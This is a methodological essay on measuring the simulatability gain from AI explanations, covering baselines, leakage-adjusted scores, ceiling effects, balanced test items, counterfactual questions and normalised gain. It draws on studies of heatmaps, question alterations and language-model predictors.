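- **Leaves (240 people).** The model distinguished two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart.
- **Foxes (241 people).** The model often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

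Each experiment had eight groups of about 30 people. One group saw no explanations, one saw placebo explanations, and six saw heatmaps, each from a different method. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new images. No explanations appeared during the tests, but participants could look back at the five images they had just studied, which reduced the memory problem that Hase and Bansal's participants had described.

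Colin and colleagues report each group's accuracy divided by that of the group that saw no explanations. The table converts their results to gains in percentage points, averaged over the three tests. Bold marks methods that were significantly better than no explanation after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Condition | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
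| Placebo | −3.0 | +1.6 | −3.8 |
| Saliency | +4.0 | **+9.6** | +0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | +9.5 | **+8.3** | −1.3 |
| SmoothGrad | **+12.4** | **+9.8** | −4.4 |
| Grad-CAM | **+20.9** | +7.4 | −6.3 |
| Occlusion | **+13.3** | +7.4 | −4.5 |
| Gradient × Input | +4.1 | +4.5 | −3.2 |

Heatmaps helped people predict the outputs for both the husky and wolf images and the leaf images, but the best method differed between the two. Saliency had the smallest gain on huskies and wolves and nearly the largest on leaves. Standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which methods would help.

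No method helped significantly with foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which parts of an image a model relies on but not what it detects there. If a heatmap highlights a fox's ears, for instance, the reader still doesn't know which shape of ear the model associates with a kit fox. They support this with the finding that the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike for foxes than for the other images. With only three sets of images, though, some other difference between the sets could explain the result. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) concludes more pessimistically that heatmaps are good enough to reveal biases in simple cases but ineffective in complex ones. That doesn't fit well with the gains on leaves, which Colin and colleagues chose as a hard task for non-experts.

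The placebo results are weak evidence for Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The placebo group scored lower than the group given no explanation in two experiments and slightly higher in the third. With about 30 people per group making 21 predictions each, the 95% interval on the difference between two groups is roughly ±5 points, even if every prediction is treated as independent. All three differences fall within that range. But the placebo helps to interpret the largest gains. If Grad-CAM had helped with huskies and wolves only by making people pay more attention, the placebo should have helped too.

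The results for foxes also show that the choice of comparison can change the conclusion. People who saw Integrated Gradients heatmaps scored 1.3 points below the unexplained group but 2.5 points above the placebo group. If the researchers had compared them only with the placebo group, they would have found a small gain from explanations that seem not to have helped.

Colin and colleagues excluded more than a third of the people they recruited, which is one weakness of the experiment. Some of those excluded had failed a check during the tests, after being assigned to a group. If one type of explanation made people more likely to fail, the people left in each group would no longer be fully comparable.

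### When the explanation gives away the answer

An unexplained group can't correct for leakage, because it has no explanation to read the answer from. Hase and colleagues developed the leakage-adjusted simulatability score to deal with the problem. The predictor, which was a language model in most of their work, forecasts each output three times:

1. From the input alone. This gives the baseline accuracy.
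2. From the explanation alone. If this forecast is correct, the explanation counts as leaking.
3. From the input and the explanation together.

They calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and then give the two results equal weight:

adjusted gain = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose that 90 out of 100 explanations leak:

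| Explanations | Correct from input alone | Correct from input and explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 leaking | 54 (60%) | 81 (90%) | +30 |
| 10 non-leaking | 6 (60%) | 3 (30%) | −30 |
| All 100 | 60 (60%) | 84 (84%) | +24 |

The raw gain is 24 points, but the adjusted gain is ½ × (30 − 30) = 0, because the explanations raised accuracy by 30 points when they gave away the answer and lowered it by 30 points when they didn't.

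Hase and colleagues found something similar when they tested explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The predictor was right 92.31% of the time with one system's explanations and 90.11% of the time with explanations written by people. The adjustment reversed this ranking, giving the system's explanations a gain of −1.31 points (±4.04) and the human explanations a gain of 14.73 points (±3.84).

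The adjustment is imperfect, partly because most explanations leak. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the human explanations for these questions leak, as do about 97% in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They don't consider leakage a fault in itself, since a good explanation often makes its conclusion obvious. But when most explanations leak, half of the score can depend on very few cases. In the worked example, one more correct forecast among the ten non-leaking explanations would raise the adjusted gain from 0 to 5 points. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that very frequent leakage may defeat the purpose of averaging the two groups.

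Another problem is that the definition of leakage groups misleading explanations with those that don't point to any answer, counting both as non-leaking. For example, one question asked when people buy more products, and the answer to be predicted was "economic boom". The explanation was "being able to use", which was one of the wrong options. It points the reader to the wrong answer, so a forecast from the explanation alone fails and the explanation counts as non-leaking.

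Leaking explanations also still account for half of the adjusted score. If the ten non-leaking explanations in the worked example had made no difference, the adjusted gain would have been 15 points, even if readers had learned nothing except the answers. *RORA* (2024) reports that existing scores, including this one, are highly sensitive to explanations that merely restate the answer. Its method starts by identifying the individual words that give the answer away.

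### Showing or hiding the explanation during the test

In a forward test, hiding the explanations of the test cases, as Hase and Bansal did, prevents leakage and is simpler than correcting for it. Im and colleagues give the extreme example of a heatmap that highlights the top half of a photograph whenever the model detects a bird and the bottom half whenever it doesn't. People who can see this heatmap during the test can predict every output without learning what the model looks for. In a counterfactual test, the predictor already knows the original output, so an explanation that restates it adds no new information and can stay visible.

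In their test with blurred photographs, Im and colleagues showed some participants explanations only while they studied examples, and showed others explanations during the test as well. Accuracy with SmoothGrad was 65.3% when the explanations were hidden during the test and 63.3% when they were visible. With Grad-CAM, it was 63.1% and 58.3%. The researchers also made artificial heatmaps that followed simple rules and gave strong hints about the right answer. Accuracy with these heatmaps was 54.2% when they were hidden and 68.1% when they were visible. Leakage would produce a difference in this direction, but with about six people per group, even a 14-point difference could be chance.

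Participants' comments suggest that they approached the task differently depending on when they could see explanations. Of those who saw explanations only while studying, 38.9% said they compared new photographs with similar examples, versus about 6% of those who could always see explanations. When the model had found no train or bus, blurring did not change its output. Explanations may also have distracted people from this easy pattern. In the unexplained group, 83.3% of participants described it, compared with 12.5% of those who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM heatmaps.

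### What is lost without a baseline

Lučić (2022), in *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, tested explanations of large errors in a retailer's sales forecasts. For each of the five most important inputs, such as advertising costs, the explanation listed the actual value and the range of values for which the target model usually made a reasonable forecast. The 44 people given explanations judged whether each of two forecasts would have a large error, and how the inputs to a third would have to change to make it reasonable. They were right 84.1% of the time on each of the first two questions and 75.0% on the third.

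Lučić could not ask the 31 people in the control group the same questions, because people in a preliminary test had found the questions confusing without explanations. Instead, she asked them whether they had enough information to tell why a forecast did or did not have a large error. The study therefore has no baseline accuracy from which to calculate a gain.

An accuracy of 84.1% is hard to interpret on its own. Lučić had told participants that only 4% of forecasts had large errors. If both test forecasts were reasonable, participants could have got them right from that figure alone. They could also have answered by checking whether the values fell within the listed ranges, without understanding anything else about the model.

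Both groups did answer the same questions about their attitudes. People who had seen explanations were more likely to agree that they understood why the model made large errors, but they did not trust it significantly more. The study is therefore better evidence of how the explanations affected people's opinions than of whether they helped people predict errors.

A different control task might have provided a baseline. The control group could have studied some past forecasts with their errors and then judged the same new forecasts as the explained group. Or Lučić could have given them a placebo table with the same layout that listed the normal range of each input across all the retailer's stores. Even if the control group had found the questions confusing and scored close to 50%, that would have been a usable baseline.

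## Choosing questions that leave room for improvement

Even with a well-matched baseline, an experiment can fail to show that an explanation is useful if people predict almost every output correctly without it. They can do this without knowing how the target model works by answering the question themselves, which works well if the model is usually right. In a counterfactual test, they can also assume the model will repeat its original answer.

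### Answering the question instead of predicting the model

Suppose someone takes a yes/no test, ignores the target model and gives her own answer to every question. Her answer matches the model's when both are right. It also matches when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to choose. If the model is right with probability a, she is right with probability h, and their errors are independent, then:

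both right = a × h

both wrong = (1 − a) × (1 − h)

match rate = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use this formula for the agreement that chance alone would produce between two observers, human or machine. Some examples:

| Model's accuracy | Person's accuracy | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 77% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 50% | Any | 50% |

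In the first row, the person's baseline accuracy is 90.5%, which leaves only 9.5 points of headroom. Half of that headroom comes from questions only the model gets wrong, and half from questions only she gets wrong. If she knew every correct answer, her baseline would be 95%, and the only outputs left to predict would be the model's errors. An explanation that let her foresee half of those errors would be very informative, but it would raise her score by just 2.5 points. This problem gets worse as the model becomes more accurate.

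In the last row, where the model is right on exactly half the questions, her own knowledge makes no difference to her score. Being right gains her points on the questions the model gets right, but loses her just as many on the questions it gets wrong. This is why studies use balanced items, on which the target model is right and wrong equally often.

The formula underestimates the baseline if people and the model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that on balanced items a person answers correctly on 90% of the questions the model gets right, but on only 50% of those it gets wrong, because the latter are harder for everyone. Her match rate is then:

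(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 70%

Shared mistakes may be one reason participants in Hase and Bansal's experiment had baselines of 63% to 71% on balanced items. Another is that participants in the forward test had already studied some of the model's outputs.

People's and models' mistakes overlap more on some tasks than on others. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-classification networks on the same pictures. For line drawings, and for pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, their errors overlapped barely more than chance would predict. Language models' mistakes seem to be more like people's. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the students' most common wrong answer more than half the time. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared answers to everyday reasoning problems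 across 22 combinations of topic and question format. In 15 of them, one small language model's responses correlated with individual people's as strongly as those people's correlated with each other's.

The overlap may be even greater if the predictor is another language model, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models, especially more accurate ones, tend to make the same errors. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, language models acting as predictors scored above 70% on several balanced datasets when they had seen only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers. Always predicting the correct answer would have scored 50%, so they must have matched at least 40% of the target model's errors.

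Researchers can measure the match rate directly, without assuming independence. They can ask a separate group to answer the test questions, without mentioning the target model, and count how often the group's answers match the model's. If the match rate is 90%, people can score 90% on the prediction test by giving their own answers.

### Repeating the model's first answer

In a counterfactual test, a person who always predicts the model's original answer is right whenever altering the question doesn't change that answer. If the model's answer changes on 10% of the altered questions, this strategy scores 90%.

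Hong and Roth found participants reasoning this way when a follow-up question was nearly a paraphrase of the original. They predicted the same answer again and were often right before they saw an explanation. One participant then saw an explanation that mentioned that the National Zoo in Washington does not currently house harbour seals, and wrote that it further supported the answer. The explanation was relevant but had no error to correct.

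### Seven ways of altering a question

Hong and Roth's experiment helps in studying the ceiling problem because it tested the same explanations with several kinds of altered question. The original questions came from StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes/no questions that require the reader to work out which facts are relevant. For the human trial, the researchers took 50 questions that GPT-4 had answered and explained, and altered each in seven ways.

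Three of the seven versions came from language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3. Their instructions were to write a follow-up question whose answer they could confidently guess from the original answer. The other four used specific changes:

- **Lexical substitution** replaces a key term with a related one. "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?"
- **Scalar adjustment** changes the strength of a word such as "all" or "always". "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
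- **Contextualization** adds one or two relevant facts. "Is this animal a good pet?" becomes "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?"
- **Presupposition flip** changes an assumption behind the question. "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" becomes a question about whether a president would visit if France had one instead of a king.

The 28 volunteers were university students with a good command of English, and most used language models frequently. They saw an original question, a "robot's" answer to it and a follow-up question. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up and briefly gave their reasons. In the second phase they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. They had to choose yes or no every time, even if guessing.

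Hong and Roth's instructions for the second phase thanked participants for "continuing" and told them that they would see the same questions. This implies that the same people took part in both phases, though Hong and Roth never say so outright. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice.

The table shows the results for 100 questions of each type. The second column gives the score for always repeating the model's original answer, calculated from how often the model changed its answer. Hong and Roth report those rates for their full set of questions, so the rates for the questions people saw may differ.

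| Type of altered question | Repeating the first answer | Baseline accuracy | With explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 50.3% | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 47.5% | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 48.3% | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Presupposition flip | 46.6% | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Contextualization | 65.1% | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Lexical substitution | 59.9% | 76% | 80% | +4 |
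| Scalar adjustment | 60.3% | 82% | 84% | +2 |

Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%. (The seven second-phase figures average 63.6%, so the gain may be slightly larger than reported.) The explanations raised people's average confidence in their predictions much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

In Hong and Roth's study, human accuracy with explanations rose for five types of question, stayed the same for one and fell for another. A gain of 6 points is only about six more correct answers out of 100. These results don't support the word "consistently" in the abstract's claim that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans". Hong and Roth also describe the human improvements as "modest and uneven", which fits the table better.

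### Why the language-model judges gained more

Hong and Roth also used two language models, which they call judges, as predictors. The judges saw explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3. The explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by an average of about 31 points, and that of the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, by about 15. Both gains are far larger than the 2-point gain in the human trial.

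Much of the difference comes from the scoring. The judges could say they were unable to guess, and the researchers counted this as an incorrect prediction. An explanation could therefore raise a judge's accuracy just by getting it to answer more often. The table shows how this affected GPT-4.1 when it read GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations and predicted GPT-4's answers to questions that GPT-4 had written.

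| | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered | 76.8% | 91.9% | +15.1 |
| Accuracy on questions answered | 86.0% | 88.1% | +2.1 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 66.0% | 80.9% | +14.9 |

If the judge's abstentions were replaced with coin flips, its accuracy would be about 77.6% without the explanation and 85.0% with it, a gain of about 7 points instead of 15. This is a fairer comparison with the human trial, where people could not abstain, although a judge that had to answer might have done better than chance.

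The other results for GPT-4's explanations follow the same pattern. Averaged over the two types of explanation and seven types of question, the weaker judge answered 53% of questions without an explanation and 84% with one, while the stronger judge went from 65% to 82%. Accuracy on the questions they answered rose by only about 2 to 3 points, which is close to the human gain. Accuracy with and without explanations isn't strictly comparable, because a judge that answers more often probably answers harder questions.

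Hong and Roth suggest that the stronger judge gained less because it already predicted well and had less room to improve. It did have less room, but part of the difference came from questions the weaker judge had declined to answer.

### Did a ceiling hold back the human gain?

The average human baseline was 61.4%, which left almost 39 points of room for improvement. The three types with baselines of 76% to 82% gained 4 points on average. The largest gain, 6 points for contextualization, came from a baseline of 76%. The three types written by language models had baselines of 46% to 58% and lost a third of a point on average. This suggests that lack of room was not the main problem, since the largest gains would then have come where the baseline was lowest.

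GPT-4.1's small improvements as a judge on contextualized questions are probably better explained by how often it already answered than by a ceiling on accuracy. Hong and Roth say it had very limited room to improve because its baseline was already 62.7%, but that leaves 37 points. In the test of Llama-3.3's post-hoc explanations, the baseline on these questions was only 29.6%, and accuracy still rose by just 3.5 points. In the test of GPT-4's post-hoc explanations, the baseline was 80.1% and the gain was 1.8 points. In both cases the judge had answered 95.5% of the questions before it saw an explanation, so it could hardly gain by answering more often.

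A ceiling could still have affected particular questions. A baseline of 76% might mean that about three-quarters of people get each question right, or that everyone gets half the questions right and about half of people get the others right. In the second case, explanations can't improve accuracy on half the questions. The participants' comments about near-paraphrases suggest that some questions were at ceiling, but we can't tell how many from the averages.

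The 36% baseline for presupposition flips points to a different problem, because guessing would score about 50%. If the answers were independent, the chance of guessing 36 or fewer right out of 100 would be well under 1%, so people seem to have been systematically wrong about how the model would respond. Reversing every prediction would have scored 64%.

The way Hong and Roth made these questions may have contributed to the score of 36%. They told GPT-4 to rewrite each question so that its answer would reverse. For instance, a rewritten question might ask whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan if the sea were 4,000 metres higher. The participants' guidelines also listed "Opposite conditions → opposite answer" as a typical pattern. Yet the model changed its answer to only 53% of the rewritten questions in the full set. A participant who always predicted a reversal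 would have scored about 53% on that set, so expecting reversals can't fully explain the lower score. Either the questions in the human trial were unusual, or people also misjudged which rewrites would change the model's answer.

GPT-4's explanations often didn't help people predict its answers to follow-up questions. In one item, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the follow-up question was whether they could if they were modified to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. GPT-4's explanation mentioned that pins have specific dimensions and weights, which suggests that the modification would change the answer. But it also mentioned that using the Oscars would damage them and disrupt the game, which suggests that the answer would stay the same. A reader can't tell which consideration would decide the new answer.

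Explanations also led some people away from correct predictions. One participant expected the model to call police officers' work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer. If an explanation corrects some predictions and makes others wrong, the average gain can be near zero even when there is much room for improvement. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a later paper by Hong and Roth, therefore counts improved, unchanged and worsened predictions separately. Experiments with people should also count them separately.

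### Balancing the questions

Hase and Bansal balanced their forward test with equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Someone who always gave the true label or always predicted "positive" would therefore score 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the altered inputs kept their original output, so always repeating that output would also score 50%. They told participants about the balancing and used the screening test to check that participants understood it.

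Their target models were right on about 81% to 83% of inputs, so on an ordinary sample, a person who knew every true label could have predicted over 80% of the outputs by assuming the model was right. Balancing the sample removed that advantage. Participants who are told how the sample was balanced know to expect many errors, which they wouldn't know in ordinary use. But they know this both with and without the explanation, so it should not by itself create a gain.

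Balancing a test is harder with more accurate models because they make fewer errors. A balanced test with 32 inputs needs 16 errors. To find them, researchers would have to check about 94 inputs for a model that is right 83% of the time, 320 for one that is right 95% of the time, and 1,600 for one that is right 99% of the time.

Some apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. Suppose that on two-fifths of the questions where a model disagrees with the key, the key is wrong and the model is right. If researchers fill half of a test with these disagreements, one question in five will have a wrong label. Someone who knows the subject well will then match the model on those questions by answering correctly, which will raise the baseline again. Researchers should check the labels by hand before using the model's apparent errors in a test.

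Original questions that the model answered wrongly are worth including in a counterfactual test, alongside ones it answered correctly. Hong and Roth found that explanations made judges less likely to repeat the original answer, particularly when that answer was wrong. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and GPT-4 writing both the post-hoc explanations and the questions, repetition fell by 8.1 percentage points overall and by 29.5 points where the original answer was wrong. The effect was much weaker for some other types of question, and it may not carry over to people.

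Room for improvement does not guarantee that an explanation will help. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, the language models used as predictors gave the true label for one set of film reviews almost 100% of the time, whichever explanations they saw. When items are balanced so that the system is right on half of them, such answers score about 50%, which leaves the other half to improve on. The explanations made almost no difference because the models kept labelling the reviews themselves instead of predicting the system's outputs.

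### Using a pilot to set the difficulty

A pilot study can show whether the questions are too easy or too hard before researchers recruit for the main trial. On a yes/no test, a baseline between about 60% and 75% is a reasonable target. It leaves at least 25 points of room for improvement and is far enough above 50% to suggest that people can do the task. A baseline close to 50% leaves more room but increases the risk of a floor effect. A baseline well below 50%, like the one for presupposition flips, is a reason to find out what people are misunderstanding.

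*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* gives some support for choosing harder tasks, but its predictors were all language models. The clearest gains from explanations came on a dataset in which the target model classified the emotion in a short text. Some of the options were easy to confuse, such as anger, annoyance and neutral, and baselines were lower than on the other datasets. The paper recommends using difficult or unfamiliar tasks and including extra errors by the target model.

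Researchers should be careful when using a small pilot to choose individual questions, because it gives a noisy estimate of how hard each one is. Suppose that ten people try each of 100 questions, and that 70% of all people would get any given question right. By chance, about 15 questions will have five or fewer correct answers. If the researchers keep those 15 because they look hard, the baseline in the main trial will still be about 70%. They should use the pilot to choose a type of question and a rough level of difficulty, and then measure the baseline again with new participants.

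Researchers should choose questions based only on the pilot scores of people who had no explanation. If they chose questions because the explanation helped in the pilot, the main trial would overstate how much it helps in general.

### Choosing alterations that could matter

Hong and Roth's data show that comparing the wording of two questions is a poor way to screen out near-paraphrases. They measured how many words had to change to turn one question into the other, adjusted for length. Lexical substitution and scalar adjustment scored about 0.2, whereas contextualization scored about 1.3. Yet the model kept its original answer to 65% of the contextualized questions and to about 60% of the other two types. Replacing "all" with "some" can reverse an answer that a long added fact might leave unchanged.

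A better check is to run the target model on the altered questions and calculate the score participants would get by always predicting its original answer. If that score is 85%, the researchers can remove some of the questions whose answers stayed the same. They shouldn't remove all of them, because participants could then score 100% by always predicting a change.

The unchanged cases also need to be plausible. If half of the alterations reverse the output and the rest only correct a spelling mistake, people can tell them apart without knowing anything about the model. *Would this change your answer?* avoids this with a program that investigates surprising behaviour in language models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although "max" did not set the largest value. When the program renamed them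 "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

The program tries 5 to 15 such edits for each behaviour. The test uses up to two that changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and up to two that changed it by no more than 15 points. It leaves out those in between, whose effect is less clear. The program had selected even the edits with little effect as promising, so a predictor can't dismiss them as obviously irrelevant.

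The researchers also filter out edits that change several things at once, and cases where the behaviour shifts for no apparent reason. For example, a small change to a prompt might turn a story's main character from Sarah into Anna. No explanation is likely to help anyone predict this, so including such questions would overstate how much explanations could improve predictions. The filters rely on a language model's judgement and could introduce biases, but the paper's conclusions were much the same without the filters.

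Another approach is to ask a different question about the same material instead of altering the original. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* takes two existing questions about one encyclopedia passage, shows the predictor the model's answer to one, and asks it to predict the model's answer to the other. The two answers can be unrelated, so repeating the first rarely works. But the questions can also overlap. In one case, the explanation said the passage didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question asked when that office was founded. The predictor correctly changed its prediction from 1890 to "not answerable", but the explanation had almost stated that answer.

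Using several kinds of alteration is safer than relying on one, because the results can differ greatly. *Would this change your answer?* cites a method for training models to give more faithful explanations. The method improved results by 35 points on questions with a planted hint, but by only 2 points on more general benchmark questions. Testing only with planted hints would have given a misleading impression of how well the method works on other questions.

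### Reweighting the gain for ordinary use

A test with balanced items contains far more errors than people would meet in ordinary use, so its average gain can be misleading. To estimate the gain on ordinary questions, researchers can calculate it separately for the questions the model gets right and wrong, and weight each by how common it is:

ordinary gain = (a × gain where the model is right) + ((1 − a) × gain where the model is wrong)

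Suppose an explanation raises people's prediction accuracy by 10 points on the model's errors and makes no difference elsewhere. The average gain is 5 points on a test set where the model is wrong on half the items. If the model is wrong 5% of the time in ordinary use, the average gain there is 0.5 points. The table also shows two other cases.

| Gain where the model is right | Gain where the model is wrong | Balanced items | Ordinary use (5% errors) |
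|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | +5.0 | +0.5 |
| −2 | +10 | +4.0 | −1.4 |
| +2 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.9 |

In the second row, the explanation makes people more alert to errors but also leads them to expect errors that don't occur. It looks helpful on balanced items but would make people's predictions worse in ordinary use.

Explanations can still be useful when the ordinary gain is small. If the model recommends treatments, its errors may do nearly all the harm, and someone who checks its work may care more about the 10-point gain on errors than about the ordinary gain. The ordinary gain is more relevant if people only need to know what the model will usually do. Researchers should therefore report the gains on errors and on correct answers separately, as well as any average. The ordinary gain will also be less precise than the size of a balanced test suggests, because with 200 balanced questions and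 a 5% error rate, 95% of the weight falls on the 100 questions that the model got right.

Counterfactual tests are harder to reweight because altered questions often have no natural frequency. Hong and Roth weight all seven types of question equally in their overall human gain. On average, people gained 4 points on the four types with specific changes and lost a third of a point on the three written by language models, so a different mix would have changed the overall result. If researchers know which kinds of change people will ask about in practice, they can weight the types accordingly. Otherwise, the separate results are more informative than the average.

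## Scoring the gain when people already predict well

Harder questions are the best remedy for a ceiling effect, but researchers can't always find enough of them. They may also want to compare explanations tested at different baseline accuracies. In either case, they have to decide whether a rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% is a smaller or larger improvement than a rise from 60% to 70%.

### Three scores for the same improvement

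The raw gain is 10 points for the rise from 60% to 70% and 5 points for the rise from 90% to 95%. Normalised gain ranks the second explanation higher, because the first produced 10 of a possible 40 points, or 25%, and the second produced 5 of a possible 10, or 50%. These percentages are also the reductions in wrong predictions, which fell by a quarter with the first explanation and by half with the second.

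The change in log-odds is a third option. The odds are the number of correct predictions for each wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

A person with 60% accuracy makes 1.5 correct predictions for each wrong one. If her accuracy rises to 70%, she makes 2.33, and her log-odds rise from 0.41 to 0.85, a change of 0.44. Going from 90% to 95% raises the odds from 9 to 19, a change of 0.75 in log-odds.

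The table adds two more explanations, C and D.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Raw gain | Normalised gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% → 70% | +10 | 25% | 0.44 |
| B | 90% → 95% | +5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| C | 60% → 75% | +15 | 37.5% | 0.69 |
| D | 90% → 94% | +4 | 40% | 0.55 |

B scores higher than A on normalised gain and log-odds, but lower on raw gain. C scores higher than D on raw gain and log-odds, but lower on normalised gain. A researcher who chooses the score after seeing the results can therefore often determine which of two options ranks higher.

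The raw gain is the easiest to interpret, because it is the number of extra correct predictions per hundred. Normalised gain is more useful when errors matter most, since a person who makes half as many mistakes may need half as much checking. Log-odds treat correct and wrong predictions symmetrically, so a fall from 40% to 30% is the same size (0.44) as a rise from 60% to 70%. The normalised gains for the same two changes are −17% and 25%. Standard statistical models of right and wrong answers also use log-odds. But few readers have a feel for a change of 0.44, and log-odds are infinite for anyone who gets everything right. A common fix for the infinite values is to add half a correct answer and half a wrong one to each person's count, which turns 20 out of 20 into odds of 20.5 to 0.5.

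Normalised gain makes most sense if an explanation has the same chance of correcting each prediction that would otherwise be wrong, and never makes a correct one wrong. If that chance is 25%, someone who starts at 60% would reach 70% and someone who starts at 90% would reach 92.5%, so both would have a normalised gain of 25%. Lucky guesses don't change this figure. On a yes/no test, someone who scores 60% may know 20% of the answers and guess the rest. If the explanation raises her score to 70%, she may now know 40%. She would then have learned 20 out of every 80 answers she didn't know, which is again 25%.

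### From physics courses to AI explanations

Normalised gain became popular through research on physics teaching. Richard Hake's *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods* (1998) compared 62 introductory courses, whose 6,542 students took a mechanics test before and after. Some classes started with much higher scores than others, so Hake divided each class's average gain by the largest gain it could have made. His later paper *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* gives the example of a class that improves from 44% to 63%. It gains 19 points out of a possible 56, so its normalised gain is 0.34. Hake has since noted that Hovland and colleagues in 1949 and Gery in 1972 had defined the same measure independently.

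Mayne and colleagues apply the same formula to AI explanations and call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − baseline accuracy) ÷ (1 − baseline accuracy)

The researchers tested 18 language models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contained records of people, and the target model had to predict something about each person, such as whether a patient had diabetes or an employee would soon leave a company. The researchers sorted values such as age into bands and paired records that differed in at most two features, which kept the altered cases realistic. When they tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause "at or after age 40". The seventh dataset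 contained computer-generated moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

The target model answered the first case in each pair and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second case twice, once seeing only the first answer and once seeing the explanation as well. No people made predictions in this study, so its figures don't show how much the explanations would help people.

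The table gives average results for six of the target models, including those with the smallest and largest gains. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Target model | Baseline accuracy | With explanation | Raw gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 (3.1 to 4.5) | 11.0% (9.1 to 13.0) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 (10.1 to 11.7) | 36.5% (34.3 to 39.0) |
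| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 (8.9 to 10.3) | 34.7% (32.3 to 37.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 (6.6 to 8.2) | 28.4% (25.6 to 30.8) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 (7.0 to 8.6) | 30.8% (28.1 to 33.5) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 (7.3 to 8.8) | 28.4% (26.1 to 30.7) |

Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the headroom. Gemini 3 Pro had a slightly larger raw gain than Gemini 3 Flash but a smaller NSG, because its baseline was lower. The intervals overlap so much that neither ranking is reliable. Normalising made little difference to most of the other comparisons, since every baseline was between 63.8% and 74.6%. The study is good evidence that explanations can help language models predict, but it doesn't show how well NSG works when baselines are close to the ceiling.

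NSG also varied widely between datasets, averaging 42.8% for the diabetes cases and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its moral choices had an NSG of −30.4%, meaning that predictors made about 30% more errors with the explanations than without them.

### How much of the gain comes from the model's own explanation

An explanation might improve predictions just because it contains sensible reasoning about the case, even if it doesn't describe how the target model reached its answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3.

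One pair of cases shows what a model's own explanation can add. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 gave her short time there as the main reason, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed to her low pay in an entry-level job despite her age and degree. In the second case, the employee had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 changed its answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that the employee would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's second answer when they read that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when they read the other model's.

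Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions, and the consistent advantage across all five families supports this. But another model's explanation still provided 88% to 95% of the NSG, so most of the benefit didn't depend on that knowledge. A high NSG is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than it first appears.

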